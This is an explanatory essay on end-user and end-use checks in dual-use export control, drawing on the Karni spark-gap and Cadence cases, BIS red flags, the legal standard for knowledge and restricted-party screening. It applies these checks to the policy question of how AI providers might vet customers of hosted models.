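# End-User and End-Use Checks in Dual-Use Export Control as a Model for Vetting AI Customers

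## Why export control checks the buyer as well as the item

Export control is the branch of trade law that governs which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and on what conditions. Much of it covers dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also help someone build or operate weapons. Most buyers of these items are factories, laboratories and hospitals, so an outright ban would mostly hurt them. Exporters and officials therefore check the buyer as well as the item. They try to establish the end user, meaning the person or organisation that will finally use the item, and the end use, meaning what that user will do with it. Some people who work on AI safety now propose similar checks on the customers of AI companies.

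### One device, two customers

A triggered spark gap is a high-speed electrical switch. Hospitals use it in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. It can also detonate a nuclear bomb, as the FBI's *From Spies and Terrorists* explains. In 2003 Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, set out to buy 200 of them for Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad. Khan's company had long supplied Pakistan's conventional and nuclear weapons programmes, according to Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005). Karni's office told the American broker that the end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, Africa's biggest public hospital. Karni later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and export violations and received a 36-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities*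 (2005).

Spark gaps were on the US control list, the government's catalogue of items whose export may need a licence (official permission for a particular export or set of exports). But a list entry describes only the device, which is the same whether it is going to Islamabad or Soweto. Refusing every sale would leave lithotripters without parts, while allowing them all would supply bomb-makers. The United States instead set the rule by country, requiring a licence for Pakistan but not for South Africa, so Karni needed only a South African address and a plausible story.

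Information about the buyer did distinguish the two sales. Mother Jones found no correspondence indicating that the hospital had ever shown interest in spark gaps. The quantity was also odd, since a spark gap in a lithotripter can fire hundreds of thousands of times and hospitals seldom need new ones. When the Iraqi health ministry asked for small numbers of spark gaps in the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed the proper use of each one. A hospital could get a new one only by returning the old one, so inspectors knew who had the spark gaps, what they were used for and how many there were.

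The list is still useful because it shows sellers which items need checking. According to Mother Jones, it covered about 3 percent of the commodities that the United States exported in 2005, so most exporters never had to consider whether their goods could be used as detonators.

### Parties, reexports and unlisted goods

Several parties can stand between a factory and an end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export control, distinguishes the purchaser, who makes the deal, from the consignees, who receive the goods. An intermediate consignee takes possession only to pass the item along. The ultimate consignee is the main recipient abroad, who is not always the end user. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Karni's plan depended on one, from Cape Town to Pakistan. South African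 law did not forbid it, Mother Jones reports, but US law did, because US obligations still apply to an item after it leaves the United States.

Weapons programmes also buy ordinary things. The trade law firm ST&R, summarising BIS guidance, mentions vacuum pumps, power supplies and spectrometers among the lightly controlled or unlisted goods that nuclear and missile buyers have sought. Governments deal with this through catch-all controls, which impose a licence duty because of the end use or end user, even if the item appears on no list. The American nuclear version, set out in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, applies to any item under BIS's jurisdiction, outside a group of exempt countries, if the exporter knows that a forbidden nuclear use awaits it. ("Know" has a broader meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech.)

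Technical knowledge can reach a foreigner without crossing a border. If a US laboratory releases controlled technology to a visiting foreign researcher, American law treats the release as an export to the researcher's country of nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* names universities, medical firms and computer firms among the organisations that typically need licences for this. The legal definition, in the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form in which software runs.

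### Two legal systems and one agreement among states

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, according to BIS's *Definitions of Terms*. An exporter finds the item's entry, notes the reason for control and looks up the destination in a country chart. Part 744 of the EAR adds restrictions that depend on the customer. It restricts exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, for certain military users, and for some supercomputers and chip factories. It also names particular foreign parties. Those on the Entity List can receive specified exports only under a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The Unverified List covers parties whose genuineness BIS could not confirm. If goods are already in transit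 when BIS tells the exporter that a licence is necessary, the exporter must stop the transaction until it has one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets common rules for the member states, whose national authorities grant or refuse most licences. For goods outside the common control list, the exporter's duty depends on what it knows. It needs a licence if the authority has told it that the goods may serve a covered weapons purpose. If the exporter learns this itself, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one where the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. The same scheme applies to unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains that an individual licence covers one end user, while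 a global licence can cover several users and countries. General licences allow exports to trusted destinations such as Japan.

A national list does little good if a neighbouring country sells the same item freely. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a group of 42 states that maintain shared lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about transfers. Members write the entries into their own law and decide for themselves whom to supply; the group issues no licences. In 2025 members revised entries for lasers and imaging sensors and removed certain temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that members decide by consensus. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that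 Russia, a member, has vetoed several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting their own controls on the blocked items. Separate groups cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological items.

### The path of a sale

Suppose a hospital in Lahore orders three spark gaps from a manufacturer in Massachusetts. The seller's staff make the first checks. They find the device on the control list, see that Pakistan requires a licence, and compare the names of everyone in the deal with government lists, a step known as restricted-party screening. They also read the order for red flags, which are circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. Three spark gaps would be an ordinary order for a hospital with lithotripters, but an order for two hundred should arouse suspicion. If nothing looks wrong, the seller has no general duty to verify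 what the customer has told it, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer guidance*.

Before applying for a licence to export nuclear-related items, the exporter must obtain a signed written statement from the end user. Under the wording reproduced on the trade website CustomsMobile, the hospital certifies that it will not use the switches, or copies of them, in prohibited nuclear activities, and that it will ask BIS before most reexports.

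When the exporter applies for a license, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consider, among other factors, whether the item suits the stated end use and whether that use suits the end user. If the papers leave doubts, the officials can send someone to the hospital before deciding, which is called a pre-license check. Once BIS grants the license, the exporter files the shipment data electronically with US customs and a freight company moves the crate. After delivery, an official may visit to check that the switches are where they should be (a post-shipment verification), though governments inspect only a few items this way.

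Karni's order avoided most of this. He first approached PerkinElmer, the manufacturer, through its French sales representative, who told him that he would need a US licence and would have to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa and not be used in nuclear work. Karni declined to go on. Khan pressed him, offering end-user information for a "genuinely medical requirement", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) later described as false. Karni then turned to a broker in Secaucus, New Jersey, which placed the order from inside the United States and arranged shipment to Cape Town. According to Mother Jones, spark gaps for medical use could go to South Africa without a licence. Officials therefore had no application to review, and nothing prompted them to check whether a hospital would need 200 switches.

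An anonymous source revealed the deal in July 2003. PerkinElmer agreed to disable the switches before they shipped, and federal agents followed the first 66 to Cape Town and on through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher at the University of Georgia, told Mother Jones that without the tip there was a fifty-fifty chance that nobody would have discovered the deals. Her estimate is a guess about one case, but the paperwork alone had not stopped the sale.

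### From switches to AI models

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers or a cloud company's. The customer sends it queries over the internet and gets answers back, but never holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When BIS tried to bring AI under a broad licensing scheme, it focused on things a buyer could hold. Its "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 set terms for advanced chips and certain model weights according to three tiers of countries (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and has not enforced it. A companion rule on chip manufacturing, which includes a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, was still in effect in mid-2026.

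A control list can cover chips and weights, but it cannot fully cover the uses of a general-purpose model. An engineer can name the two uses of a spark gap that matter, but nobody can list in advance everything a language model might help with. Classifying the model itself would give the same result for every customer. Providers can train a model to refuse some requests and can filter others, but a security tester and a thief may ask the same question about the same software, and a filter strict enough to stop the thief will often stop the tester too. The proposal is therefore to leave ordinary abilities open to everyone and supply the hazardous ones only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

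Exporters can examine buyers partly because the control list has already spared most sales from close scrutiny. The analogy is weaker for an AI provider with no such list, which must either vet everyone or find a substitute, such as a short set of dangerous abilities that stay switched off by default. Someone then has to decide which abilities belong in that set, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Vetting can also fail even when the buyer names an end user and a purpose, as Karni did.

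### How a hosted model differs from a shipped good

| | Shipped dual-use item | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Passes to the buyer | Stays with the provider |
| Delivery | One or a few consignments | Query by query, while the account is open |
| Sight of the use | Little or none after delivery, unless someone visits | The provider can record queries and answers |
| Stopping supply | The seller can refuse only the next order | The provider can cut off access at once |
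| What nobody can recall | Often the item, though an inspector may still find it | The answers, which the customer can copy freely |
| Customers | Comparatively few, with time to examine an order | Possibly millions, who sign up in minutes |
| Physical trace | A crate needs a delivery address | An account needs only a connection |
| Government's part | Licences, customs filings and some inspections | No routine equivalent for each new customer |

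The practical differences matter whether or not the law counts remote use as an export.

Because an AI provider keeps the model, it can vet a customer throughout the relationship. It can start the customer on limited access, compare the stated purpose with months of actual queries, and withdraw access. PerkinElmer never had that power. An exporter must decide before the goods ship, based on some documents and the buyer's word, and gets most of its chances to vet the buyer by then.

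Query records show what a customer asked but seldom why, and a careful person can split a harmful project into requests that look harmless. Many customers are businesses that build products on the model and pass along requests from their own users. The provider is then in roughly the same position as a manufacturer selling to a distributor, because it can see the requests but may not know who the end users are.

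Cutting off a customer's access stops only future queries, so it protects less when the customer needs little help. A provider has many chances to notice someone who needs weeks of troubleshooting, but someone who lacks a single fact may need only one answer. The provider can then learn very little from the number of queries, whereas the quantity in Karni's order should have looked suspicious.

The number of customers may be the hardest difference to work around. An exporter can easily spare an hour of staff time to check an order for 200 specialised switches, but an hour on each of a million new accounts would add up to roughly 500 years of full-time work. A provider that wants checks as thorough as an exporter's has to either automate them and accept the errors or limit them to a small group of customers. It also has no delivery address to check. Agents could trail the spark gaps across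 three countries because the goods had to be physically delivered, whereas the person behind an account can give one country at sign-up and work from another.

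## Red flags and what a seller is taken to know

American rules let an exporter take a buyer's word unless something about the sale looks wrong, in which case the exporter must find out more. Whether a company has broken the law often depends on what it knew at the time, so the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define knowledge broadly enough to include some sellers who deliberately avoided learning the facts.

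### What counts as knowledge

Some restrictions, such as the licence requirement for exporting spark gaps to Pakistan, apply whatever the seller believes. Others, including the catch-all controls, apply only if the seller knows a particular fact. A separate rule bars anyone from proceeding with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The EAR's definition of "knowledge", which BIS (2024) repeated in guidance to industry, covers a seller's positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. It also covers "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will exist. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The rules use "reason to know" and "reason to believe" to mean the same thing as "knowledge".

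Suppose a dealer sells unlisted vacuum pumps. If the buyer says in an email that the pumps are for enriching uranium for a bomb, and the dealer ships them anyway, the dealer has positive knowledge. If the buyer mentions only a "special project", but the dealer recognises the delivery address as a weapons laboratory, the dealer is probably aware of a high probability that the pumps are for weapons. If the dealer begins to suspect something and tells the staff to stop asking where pumps are going, officials can infer awareness from this avoidance of the facts. But if the dealer is deceived by an ordinary order from a plausible factory, the dealer did not know, and the catch-all control did not apply to the sale.

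The definition gives no figure for "high probability". A seller who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of diversion cannot tell from the text whether that qualifies.

### Look, ask, then decide

BIS explains how to act under this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR. The guidance indicates what the agency will look for after something has gone wrong, though BIS states at the start that it does not change or interpret the regulations.

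The exporter first looks for abnormal circumstances. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of training slides for exporters by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, reduces this to three questions: whether the customer is on a government list, whether the transaction makes sense, and whether there are red flags. An exporter that finds a red flag must inquire about the end use, the end user or the destination. In Asher Karni's case, phoning the hospital might have been enough.

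After the inquiry, the exporter weighs all the information again. Some red flags have innocent explanations. For example, a sudden change of delivery address is less suspicious once the exporter learns that a fire has damaged the original building. If the exporter can explain the red flag, it may ship. If it remains worried, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually as a licence application. An exporter that ships without resolving the red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge.

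BIS also tells firms not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. Its example is a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy doesn't protect the firm and usually counts against it when BIS sets a penalty. BIS can also treat a firm as knowing what its employee knows. Firms therefore need a way for salespeople to report what they hear to a senior person who can stop a sale, and failing to create one can itself be self-blinding.

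This arrangement places little burden on honest traders, because most orders raise no red flag and need no inquiry. But sellers may also never question a buyer who has a sensible story, orders a normal quantity and pays by an ordinary method. Red flags work best against buyers who are careless, in a hurry, or seeking something that is hard to explain with a cover story.

### The current list

The supplement had 12 red flags in 2004, most of them dating from the 1980s, and 29 by early 2026. BIS added eight in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), and two more during 2025.

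The two newest red flags have had little effect. Number 29 concerns buyers that are partly owned by listed companies. BIS suspended it in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. Number 28 concerns companies that supply computing power for training certain AI models, and it identifies those models by the control-list entry for their weights. BIS removed that entry in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so the flag no longer identifies any models. Exporters can apply the other 27 flags as written.

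Many of the older red flags concern the buyer's behaviour. The buyer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, have little business background, or want a product without knowing what it can do. The buyer may also be vague about whether the goods will stay in the country.

Other red flags concern the fit between the product and its stated user. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Chip-making equipment bound for a country without an electronics industry is also a red flag, as is an order of spare parts for a hundred military machines when the country has two. One of the red flags added in December 2024 is a chip factory ordering tools more advanced than its own production process could use.

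The supplement's only red flag about payment is a buyer offering cash for a very expensive item when the terms of sale call for financing. In their slides, Kawasaki and colleagues also warn freight forwarders about payment from a company in a different country with no apparent connection to the deal.

The routing flags include vague delivery dates, out-of-the-way destinations, an abnormal shipping route, unsuitable packaging, and a freight company named as the final destination. A buyer that declines routine installation, training or maintenance is also suspicious. A factory that meant to run a complicated machine would usually want that help, and refusing it keeps the supplier's engineers from seeing where the machine is.

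Most of the newer entries concern the buyer's links to other parties. A distributor with no factory may order equipment that suppliers normally customise for the end user, which leaves the real user unknown. A new customer may share senior managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List, or may ask for something that the supplier designed for a customer now on that list. In either case, the new customer may have taken over the listed company's work. If a bridge or tunnel connects the buyer's building to an advanced chip plant, the seller has to treat the two as one facility until BIS advises otherwise.

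These entries require much more of a seller than the bakery example does. A salesperson can notice a strange order, but recognising a listed company's former engineers requires records and some industry knowledge. One entry for chip foundries depends on whether a product contains high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS provides a method for estimating the transistor count from the density of the manufacturing process and the area of the chip.

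In May 2025, BIS published further red flags outside the supplement, covering the diversion of AI chips, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. A policy statement from the same month also covered services. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a company should see a red flag if its chips or support will help train AI models for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The company must then consider whether it has knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

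### Letters from the government

BIS often has information about a buyer that no seller could find, and it shares some of this privately. In March 2024 it began sending companies "supplier list" letters, which name foreign parties that, according to commercial trade data, have been diverting goods to Russia. The goods fall into 50 categories that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes. A company can receive a letter even if it has never dealt with anyone named in it. The letter does not forbid a sale, but the company should examine any order from those parties closely for red flags.

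Other letters go further. In a "red flag" letter, BIS tells a company that one of its customers may have unlawfully passed on the same type of item before. BIS then expects the company to find positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and to record how it reached that conclusion. In a "Project Guardian" request, BIS asks a firm to watch for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular item, hold any matching order and call the local enforcement office. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement, and ignoring it is a violation in itself.

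A company that has received a red flag letter can hardly argue later that it was unaware of the risk. BIS treats going ahead despite an unresolved warning as an aggravating factor. Helping with a Guardian request can reduce a company's penalty, even for unrelated conduct. One weakness of the letters is that they are private, so the buyer can try another supplier that has received no warning.

This practice would carry over easily to AI companies. A government that learned the names of a weapons institute's purchasing agents could give them to providers of hosted models, as it does to pump manufacturers, before the agents did anything odd on the service.

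### The safe harbour that BIS withdrew

An exporter that has investigated a red flag still has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and BIS may disagree years later. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a way to settle this in advance. The exporter would meet the ordinary licence requirements, check the parties against government lists, resolve any red flags and report to BIS in writing how it had done so. If BIS agreed, or said it would not respond, the exporter would be safe from penalties based on what it should have known, unless it actually knew of the problem or had left out important facts. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

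The same proposal would have changed the definition of knowledge by replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and by treating a seller as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would have concluded. BIS argued that this only clarified existing practice, since companies already treated a likely problem as a highly probable one. But under the new wording, a seller who saw a 60 percent chance of diversion would clearly have had knowledge, and an inattentive seller who never formed a suspicion could have been treated as having it too.

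BIS received 18 comments on the proposal, nine of them from associations. The most common opinion was that the new definition changed the substance of the rule. Several commenters predicted that few firms would use the safe harbour, and some thought an ordinary licence application would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006 because it had concluded that the changes would neither clarify the public's duties nor make the regulations more effective, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2006).

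A similar scheme for AI customers would face an even stronger form of the same objection about speed. A buyer of industrial equipment may tolerate a wait of 45 days, but someone opening an account expects access in minutes. Approving a provider's general vetting procedure seems more practical than reviewing each customer individually.

### What Cadence's staff knew

In the 2025 case against Cadence Design Systems, the seller continued to supply a customer despite plain red flags. Cadence makes electronic design automation tools, the software and hardware engineers use to design chips. Its Chinese subsidiary supplied a customer known as CSCC, which was connected with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), Cadence and the subsidiary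 exported tools, or caused their export, at least 59 times before Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020 because of CSCC's connection with NUDT.

Some employees knew who the customer was. At least one told colleagues to call it CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, according to the statement of facts summarised in Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*. CSCC and NUDT shared personnel, Cadence equipment was on the university's campus, and some communications referred to NUDT directly. DLA Piper (2025) lists these among the signs the company failed to act on.

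The violations continued when Cadence ended its relationship with CSCC. Cadence agreed to assign its CSCC contracts to Phytium, another company linked to NUDT, and to transfer technology it had already exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said Cadence knew or had reason to know at the time that the two companies were closely linked, including through overlapping personnel. BIS counted two more violations between about November 2020 and February 2021. In December 2024, it added a very similar situation to its list of red flags, in which a successor company shares staff with the earlier customer.

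Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy. The BIS penalty was $95 million, and the criminal fine and forfeiture came to nearly $118 million. Because the agencies credited part of one payment against the other, the total was just over $140.6 million. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* describes the case as the first significant corporate settlement to use the full definition of knowledge, including awareness of a high probability. The firm notes that the customer had supplied a letter of assurance and end-use certifications, which did not outweigh the red flags.

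A longer list of red flags would have made little difference here, because the information was already inside the company but did not reach anyone both able and inclined to stop the sales. According to the statement of facts, Cadence had one export control officer responsible for its compliance programme, while some employees earned commissions for meeting sales quotas. Because Cadence settled, no judge had to decide how much its headquarters would have had to notice to be "aware of a high probability" if employees had concealed nothing.

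### Red flags for a customer who receives nothing

Some of the signs in the Cadence case, such as shared personnel and messages that name the real customer, would also appear in the sale of a hosted AI model. But a provider that installs nothing would never have seen the equipment on the campus. The table below sorts the main red flags by whether they depend on a shipment, and the right-hand column lists what a provider could look at instead.

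| Red flag in a sale of goods | With a hosted model | What the provider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no business background | Keeps its meaning | A company with no trace in public registers |
| Evasive answers about end use | Keeps its meaning | Vague or changing answers, if somebody asks |
| Product unsuited to the buyer's trade | Keeps its meaning | A bakery that requests restricted biology or hacking abilities |
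| Managers shared with an Entity List company | Keeps its meaning | The same people behind a business account |
| Freight company as final destination | Lapses | Nothing, as there is no delivery |
| Unsuitable packaging or vague delivery dates | Lapses | Nothing, as there is no delivery |
| Installation or training declined | Lapses | Little, since most customers need neither |
| Cash offered for an expensive item | Needs a counterpart | A prepaid card, or a payer with no visible link to the customer |
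| Abnormal shipping route | Needs a counterpart | Connections from places that do not match the stated address |
| Quantity beyond the buyer's needs | Needs a counterpart | Far more use than the stated purpose requires, or a different kind |
| Doubt about whether the buyer will reexport | Needs a counterpart | Queries from many unrelated people through one account |
| New customer wants an item designed for a listed one | Needs a counterpart | A new account that resumes the work of a closed one |

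The red flags that still apply to AI customers are weaker evidence than they are in export control. A bakery has no use for several sophisticated lasers, but it can use a language model for many things, from bookkeeping to recipes. Product fit therefore helps only when a customer asks for something special, such as access to abilities that the provider normally blocks. A lack of business background is less suspicious because students and hobbyists, who seldom order industrial machinery, often use AI. Evasiveness shows most clearly in conversation, and a customer filling in an online form can take as long as it likes to write a smooth answer.

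Usage data contains many similar red flags, but most have innocent explanations. People travel, share office accounts and route their connections through other countries for privacy. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone the provider should refuse, and that a warning sign flags 90 percent of those accounts and 1 percent of the rest. Among a million accounts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Spending an hour on each flagged account would take about five years of full-time work, and fewer than one in a hundred of these checks would uncover a real problem. These figures are invented, but any rare kind of misuse produces the same difficulty. An exporter must resolve every red flag before shipping, but an AI provider would probably have to combine several weak signs before asking a person to investigate.

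BIS has mostly avoided behavioural signs in its own rules on remote computing. Red flag 28 depended on where the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters and on the kind of model it was training. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes a similar approach to data centres abroad. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they have knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. A data centre can learn an owner's location from company records and measure how much capacity it supplies, so it does not have to guess at anyone's intentions. But a test this simple will miss a dangerous customer from a friendly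 country.

### Does a provider know what is in its logs?

A customer might sign up online and, over several weeks, tell a model about a missile guidance system the customer is building for a company on the Entity List. The provider stores the conversations, but no employee reads them. If an exporter's salesperson had heard the same things, the exporter would have knowledge of them, but it is less clear that the AI provider does.

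The EAR may not apply to such a service, since BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use hosted software is not an export if they cannot download it, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. But anyone writing a similar duty for AI providers would have to answer the question.

One argument for treating the provider as having knowledge rests on the ban on self-blinding. The provider receives logs in the normal course of business. If it analyses them for billing or to improve its product, it can hardly claim that it cannot read them, and searching them for everything except misuse looks like an attempt to avoid finding it. Automated sign-up also removes the salesperson who might have heard something suspicious. Leaving end use off the sign-up form keeps a company about as ignorant as telling sales staff not to discuss it.

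Banks offer a precedent because they too handle more transactions than their staff could read. In October 2024 BIS advised them to screen customers when they join and afterwards. It also advised them to look for red flags after transactions and to act where necessary before handling more business for the same customer, according to *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024). Davis Polk notes that a bank that finances a deal despite red flags can have knowledge imputed to it. Reviewing activity afterwards would also suit an AI provider, which could examine one week's use before allowing the next.

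However, the EAR's definition of knowledge refers to the conscious disregard of facts "known to a person", and a line in a conversation that nobody has read is not known to anyone. The 2004 proposal would have deleted those words and asked what a reasonable person would have concluded, but BIS withdrew it. An exporter also has no duty to verify a customer's statements when nothing seems wrong. Searching every conversation for red flags would be a much larger task than BIS gives a seller of pumps, and it would intrude on many people who have done nothing suspicious.

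Another objection is practical: if a provider were taken to know the contents of every conversation it stored, it could reduce its liability by storing less. It might sincerely say it was protecting its customers' privacy, but it would also lose information about how they use the model.

The case against treating a provider as knowing what its logs contain seems stronger when the logs are raw, but it weakens once the provider's own software has marked an account as suspicious. An alert is more or less a red flag, because the company has picked out that information as looking wrong. A provider that leaves its alerts unread is in a position uncomfortably like Cadence's. Large business customers are an easier case because they usually deal with a human account manager, and BIS's approach would impute that manager's knowledge to the company in the ordinary way.

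A rule for AI providers could avoid much of this argument by stating what the provider must scan for and how soon a person must look at an alert. One idea in the withdrawn 2004 text would help to decide how much checking to require. BIS proposed that an inquiry should be "reasonable for a party in your circumstances", and expected more from a manufacturer negotiating the sale of specially ordered equipment than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. On the same principle, a provider that negotiates a customer's access to restricted abilities would have to read that customer's logs much more closely than those of someone using a free account.

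## Screening customers against lists and tracing their owners

Restricted-party screening is the easiest of the exporter's checks to run on a million AI accounts, because a computer can compare a customer's name with a government list in a fraction of a second. Following up a red flag takes a person's time and judgement. Screening accurately is harder, because many people share a name with somebody on a list, and an unlisted company may belong to a listed one.

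### What each list does

Three US departments (Commerce, State and the Treasury) keep lists of parties whom Americans may not supply, or may supply only on conditions. These five matter most to a seller of dual-use items:

| List | Department | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS) | The seller needs a licence for the items that the party's entry specifies |
| Denied Persons List | Commerce (BIS) | The seller may not deal with the party in any way that its denial order forbids |
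| Unverified List | Commerce (BIS) | The seller has a red flag to resolve before going ahead |
| Military End-User List | Commerce (BIS) | The seller needs a licence for a fixed set of items |
| Specially Designated Nationals List | Treasury | Americans generally may not do business with the party at all |

Each Entity List entry sets its own terms, so exporters may need a licence to send one company anything under BIS's jurisdiction, but need one for another company only for certain goods. A denial order, which BIS usually issues against someone who has broken the export rules, forbids dealings outright. BIS often adds parties to the Unverified List after a failed visit. The Military End-User List is incomplete by design, and the licence requirement also covers military users that BIS has not named, if the exporter knows they are military users.

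The Treasury's list is the most relevant to an AI company. Its sanctions cover services and payments as well as goods, so they can forbid a subscription even if nothing crosses a border. The Treasury also keeps several narrower lists. One of them, for certain sectors of the Russian economy, restricts financing and debts longer than 90 days, which matters more to a lender than to a seller who takes payment in advance.

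The Commerce Department combines all of these with the State Department's lists in a free search engine and data feed, described in the International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List*. A third-party copy of the data, *US Consolidated Screening List*, contains 25,660 entities and 31,341 aliases across 12 lists. Because the combined version is only an aid, a company must check the official notice in the Federal Register and the responsible department's own list before acting on a match. A company with customers outside the United States may also have to screen them against foreign lists, such as the European Union's, which the American tool leaves out.

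### How a program matches a name

Customers rarely type their names exactly as they appear on the government's list, so screening software starts by normalising both names, which means reducing them to a common form. It converts letters to lowercase, removes punctuation and accents, and ignores words such as "Ltd" and "Company" that thousands of firms share. For example, the invented name "AL-NOOR Trading Co., Ltd." would then match "Al Noor Trading Company" exactly.

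Names from other alphabets are harder to match because they can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. The same Arabic name can be written as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed. In 2014 the consolidated search found only literal matches, so Burns (2014) advised exporters on a trade-law blog to also use the Treasury's search tool, which could find similar spellings. The consolidated search now has a "fuzzy" mode too, which scores each result by how closely it matches.

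A simple way to calculate a score is to count the single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into the other. The program divides that number by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from one. Mohammed and Muhammad differ in two of eight letters, so they score 75 percent. Martin and Marvin are different names, but they differ in only one of six letters and score 83 percent.

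A company that set its threshold at 80 percent would get an alert for Martin when the list had Marvin, but not for Muhammad when the list had Mohammed. Software designers can reduce this problem with tables of known spellings or codes for how a name sounds. The company still has to choose a threshold, and a lower one will catch more listed parties but also flag more innocent customers.

A person or a second program then has to decide whether each alert is a true match. Suppose a customer called Muhammad Hassan matches a listed man of the same name. If the list gives a birth year of 1961 and the customer's passport gives 1998, they are almost certainly different people. A birth date that the customer typed into a form proves very little, since a listed person can enter a false one. Where the list has no birth date, a reviewer can compare addresses and countries. For companies, the reviewer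 can compare addresses and registration numbers. An address can also be a match by itself, because BIS restricts some addresses as well as names.

A customer who matches no list today may be added to one later. An exporter can stop screening a buyer once the item has shipped, but an AI provider has to keep screening for as long as the account stays open. It can do this efficiently by comparing each day's additions to the lists with all its existing customers, and each new or renamed customer with the full lists. Reviewers should record why they cleared an alert, or the same false match may trigger another one the next day.

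The government's data can also fall behind. The consolidated files update at 5 a.m. every day, but only with the changes each agency has supplied. *CSL Search* (2025), a printout of the search page from October 27, 2025, was made during a lapse in US government funding. It shows no result for a company called Brinc Drones and a notice that content updates would resume after the lapse. The search therefore showed only that the company was not in the data as of the last update.

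### How many alerts are real

When targets are rare, most alarms are false, as the example of behavioural warning signs showed, but a provider can do a good deal to improve the results of name matching. A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to restricted parties. Its screening software catches 95 percent of the restricted parties and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

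The software correctly flags 95 accounts, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent customers, or 1 percent. Only 0.94 percent of the 10,094 alerts are correct. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, which is most of a year's work for one person.

Now suppose the provider has seen every customer's passport and also compares birth date and country. If that cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the software flags about 100 innocent customers instead of 9,999. Nearly half of the alerts are then real, and one person can review them all in a week.

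Alternatively, the provider could screen only the people who ask for restricted abilities. If 2,000 people apply and 20 of them are restricted parties, even the original software would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag about 20 other applicants.

| Screening method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only, all 1,000,000 accounts | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | About 1,700 hours |
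| Names, verified birth dates and countries, all accounts | 95 | 100 | 49% | About 33 hours |
| Names only, 2,000 applicants for restricted abilities | 19 | 20 | 49% | Under 7 hours |

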